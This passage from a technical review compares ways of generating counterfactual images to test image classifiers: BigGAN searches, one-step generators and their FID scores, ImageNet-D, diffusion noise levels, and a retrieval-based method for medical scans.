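where $h_k$ gives the activations of layer $k$ in an adversarially trained ResNet-50, $w_k$ corrects for the size of the layer and $\delta t = 1/T$. Noise that fools an ordinary classifier gains nothing here, because it does little to shift a robust network's activations in the direction of the target class. The search then frees the far end and pulls it towards the input for as long as the classifier still gives the target answer.

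The score favours this method somewhat, since it is also computed from the features of a robust network. But this method also has the lowest ordinary FID, at 8.3 against 12.7 to 23.5 for the others. *Looking in the mirror* describes the same problem in training a generator. When the researchers penalised the pixel distance between the original and edited images, the generator learned to add invisible noise that changed the classifier's answer.

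### Image quality and cost in 2026

BigGAN-deep's FID at 256 pixels was 6.9. Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, reached 0.72 with a generator that needs a single pass per image. Real validation photographs score worse, at 1.68. Their score is not zero because the FID compares them with the training photographs. Two other papers came close to 0.72 with different methods. *One-Step Generative Modeling via Wasserstein Gradient Flows* (2026) reports 1.29 in one step, and *An End-to-End Latent-Rollout Approach for Pushing Few-Step ImageNet-256 Generation to FID 1.11* (2026) reports 1.11 in a few steps.

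Generated pictures can have a lower FID than real photographs without being better. Yang and colleagues trained their generators to lower the FID directly, and people still preferred the real photographs. For a broader measure, they computed the same distance with six networks, divided each distance by the one for validation photographs, and averaged the six ratios, so real photographs score 1.

| Generator, 256 pixels | Passes per image | FID | Average ratio, six networks |
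|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN-deep (2018) | 1 | 6.9 | not measured |
| JiT-L | 200 | 2.59 | 10.73 |
| JiT-L, retrained on the FID alone | 1 | 0.73 | 12.75 |
| SiT-XL/2 with REPA | up to 500 | 1.42 | 5.45 |
| pMF-H, retrained with three networks | 1 | 0.77 | 1.89 |
| Validation photographs | none | 1.68 | 1.00 |

The figure for BigGAN-deep comes from Brock and colleagues, while Yang and colleagues measured the others themselves. Small differences between the two sources therefore mean nothing, but this gap is far too large for the difference in source to matter.

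The third row shows a risk in testing classifiers with a generator retrained on the FID alone. Retraining JiT-L this way gave it a nearly perfect FID but made its average over the six networks worse. A generator trained to score well with Inception, the ImageNet classifier used to compute the FID, could easily score well with another ImageNet classifier for the same reasons, and the test would then miss faults that the two classifiers share. Retraining with several kinds of network should reduce this risk.

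For classifier research, the drop from hundreds of passes to one matters more than the last few tenths of FID. BigGAN was convenient because a search could differentiate $f(G(z,y))$ with little compute, and the same search is impractical through 500 passes. One-step generators make it practical again, although each pass takes more compute, since pMF-H has 935 million weights and BigGAN-deep's 128-pixel generator has 50.4 million. A one-step generator made from a flow model also takes noise with as many numbers as its output, so it doesn't have BigGAN's bottleneck of 140 numbers. Whether its inversions are good still needs testing.

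### Text-to-image models and data from outside ImageNet

A text-to-image model takes a written description instead of a class. A researcher can ask for a lemon surrounded by leaves, which BigGAN seldom produces. These models were trained on captioned pictures from the web, so they can also avoid the problem of a generator sharing the classifier's training data. Their training pictures may include camels on snow and grass as well as on sand.

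*ImageNet-D* (2024) builds a test set this way with Stable Diffusion, using text to vary backgrounds and other properties in search of realistic pictures that vision models, including CLIP, get wrong. The pictures are more convincing than objects pasted onto new backgrounds, and far cheaper to make than ObjectNet's photographs.

Because the makers looked for failures, accuracy on the set doesn't estimate how often a classifier fails on ordinary photographs. Accuracy also depends on which models they used to find the failures. A newer classifier may score much better partly because it makes different mistakes, so scores from 2024 are a poor guide to the classifiers of late 2026. Each image's label comes from the prompt, so people have to confirm that the image shows the object, as they did with BigGAN.

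When a generator has wider training data, a classifier trained on ImageNet may fail on a generated camel because of the picture's style, regardless of what the camel is standing on. Style can shift easily. For example, Yang and colleagues retrained a text-to-image model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, to generate images in one pass, using 60,000 stylised pictures as the reference. The model took on the stylised look while still following the prompts recognisably. As with BigGAN, the remedy is to compare the classifier's answers on two pictures that share the style but differ in the snow.

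### What replaces the layer

BigGAN's layers let a researcher choose roughly how coarse an edit would be. In a diffusion model, the nearest substitute is the amount of noise added to the photograph at the start. Suppose pixel values run from −1 to 1, and a pale sky differs from the hills below it by 0.2. At the step where $\bar\alpha_t = 0.5$, the photograph and the noise each have a weight of about 0.71. The difference shrinks to 0.14, and noise five times as large hides it in any single pixel. But averaging over a 32×32 patch divides the noise by 32, to about 0.022, which is a sixth of the difference. Noise at this level therefore hides single hairs and blades of grass but preserves the boundary between sky and hills.

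A little noise therefore lets the model redraw only fine texture, while a lot lets it redraw the layout as well. This follows from the arithmetic of noise, so it should hold for any diffusion model that works on pixels. To find out how classifiers respond, a researcher could repeat Dunn and colleagues' layer-group test with several starting noise levels in place of the layer groups, and compare classifiers at each level.

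Network blocks are a less natural substitute. BigGAN's blocks work on progressively finer grids, which partly explains why edits to early blocks are coarse. Transformer generators such as SiT and JiT use the same grid in every block, so this explanation doesn't apply to them. In a model with many steps, each block also runs at every step, so a researcher would have to choose both a block and a range of steps. Oueslati and colleagues show that an internal layer can work as a set of controls, but they trained their layer of named concepts for that purpose, whereas BigGAN's layers developed their coarse-to-fine order without being explicitly trained to.

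A user can name the desired change in a text prompt, but not by choosing a layer. *ImageNet-D* is evidence that prompts can produce changes that matter to classifiers. However, a prompt doesn't limit how much of the image changes. Asking for snow may also produce a different camel, colder light and a new camera angle. Starting both versions from the same noise, or from the same partly noised photograph, should preserve more of the scene. *FiRe* also criticizes text-guided counterfactual methods for depending on information from outside the classifier under test.

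### Doing without a generator

*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) argues against using generators at all, because a generator is itself a black box. When an edited picture changes the classifier's answer, it is hard to separate what the classifier has learned from the generator's biases and artefacts of the search.

Their alternative retrieves evidence from real images. For a brain scan that a classifier labels "no tumour", it works like this:

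1. In advance, take the scans that the classifier labels "tumour". A tool called ReX covers different parts of each scan and finds a small set of pixels that is enough for that answer.
2. Find the "tumour" scan closest to the new one, and list the brightness values in its set of pixels.
3. Place a small rectangle on the new scan, at the centre of where the other scan's set lies.
4. Move each pixel in the rectangle step by step towards the nearest value on the list, until the classifier answers "tumour".
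5. If that fails, try a larger rectangle.

They tested it on 560 brain scans and 277 photographs of skin that the classifiers had labelled negative, and compared it with a GAN and a diffusion model. A version that uses sets of pixels both sufficient and necessary for the classifier's answer worked best at small distances. It changed the answer for 85 percent of brain scans within an LPIPS distance of 0.25, and for 67 percent of skin photographs within 0.48. When larger changes were allowed, the generators succeeded more often on the skin photographs. The GAN's pictures also looked much more like one another than the originals did, apparently because it had learned one change that worked and applied it to every image.

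This is good evidence that generators can change far more of an image than the classifier requires, but weaker evidence that the small changes explain anything. The main measure rewards changing the classifier's answer while staying close to the original, which adversarial noise also does. Kelly and colleagues reply that an audit doesn't need realistic images, because if a meaningless patch turns "healthy" into "tumour", that fault is worth exposing. Such a patch does prove that a fault exists, but a hospital also needs to know whether the fault will affect real scans, and a patch that no scanner would produce can't show that.

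The link to the retrieved evidence is also weaker than it sounds, because the method keeps the brightness values but discards their arrangement, so the tumour's shape and texture are not carried over to the new scan. Shifting the same rectangle towards arbitrary brightness values would show whether the retrieved values matter, but none of the six methods in the comparison does this. ReX has a different problem, because covering parts of a scan with a constant value makes it as unlike the classifier's training images as anything a generator produces.

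The method would be harder to use on ImageNet. Brain scans line up with one another, so the place where one scan shows a tumour is a sensible place to edit another, but two photographs of dogs don't line up this way. The copy/paste tests of Casper and colleagues don't need images to line up, because they move a whole natural object with its shape and texture intact.
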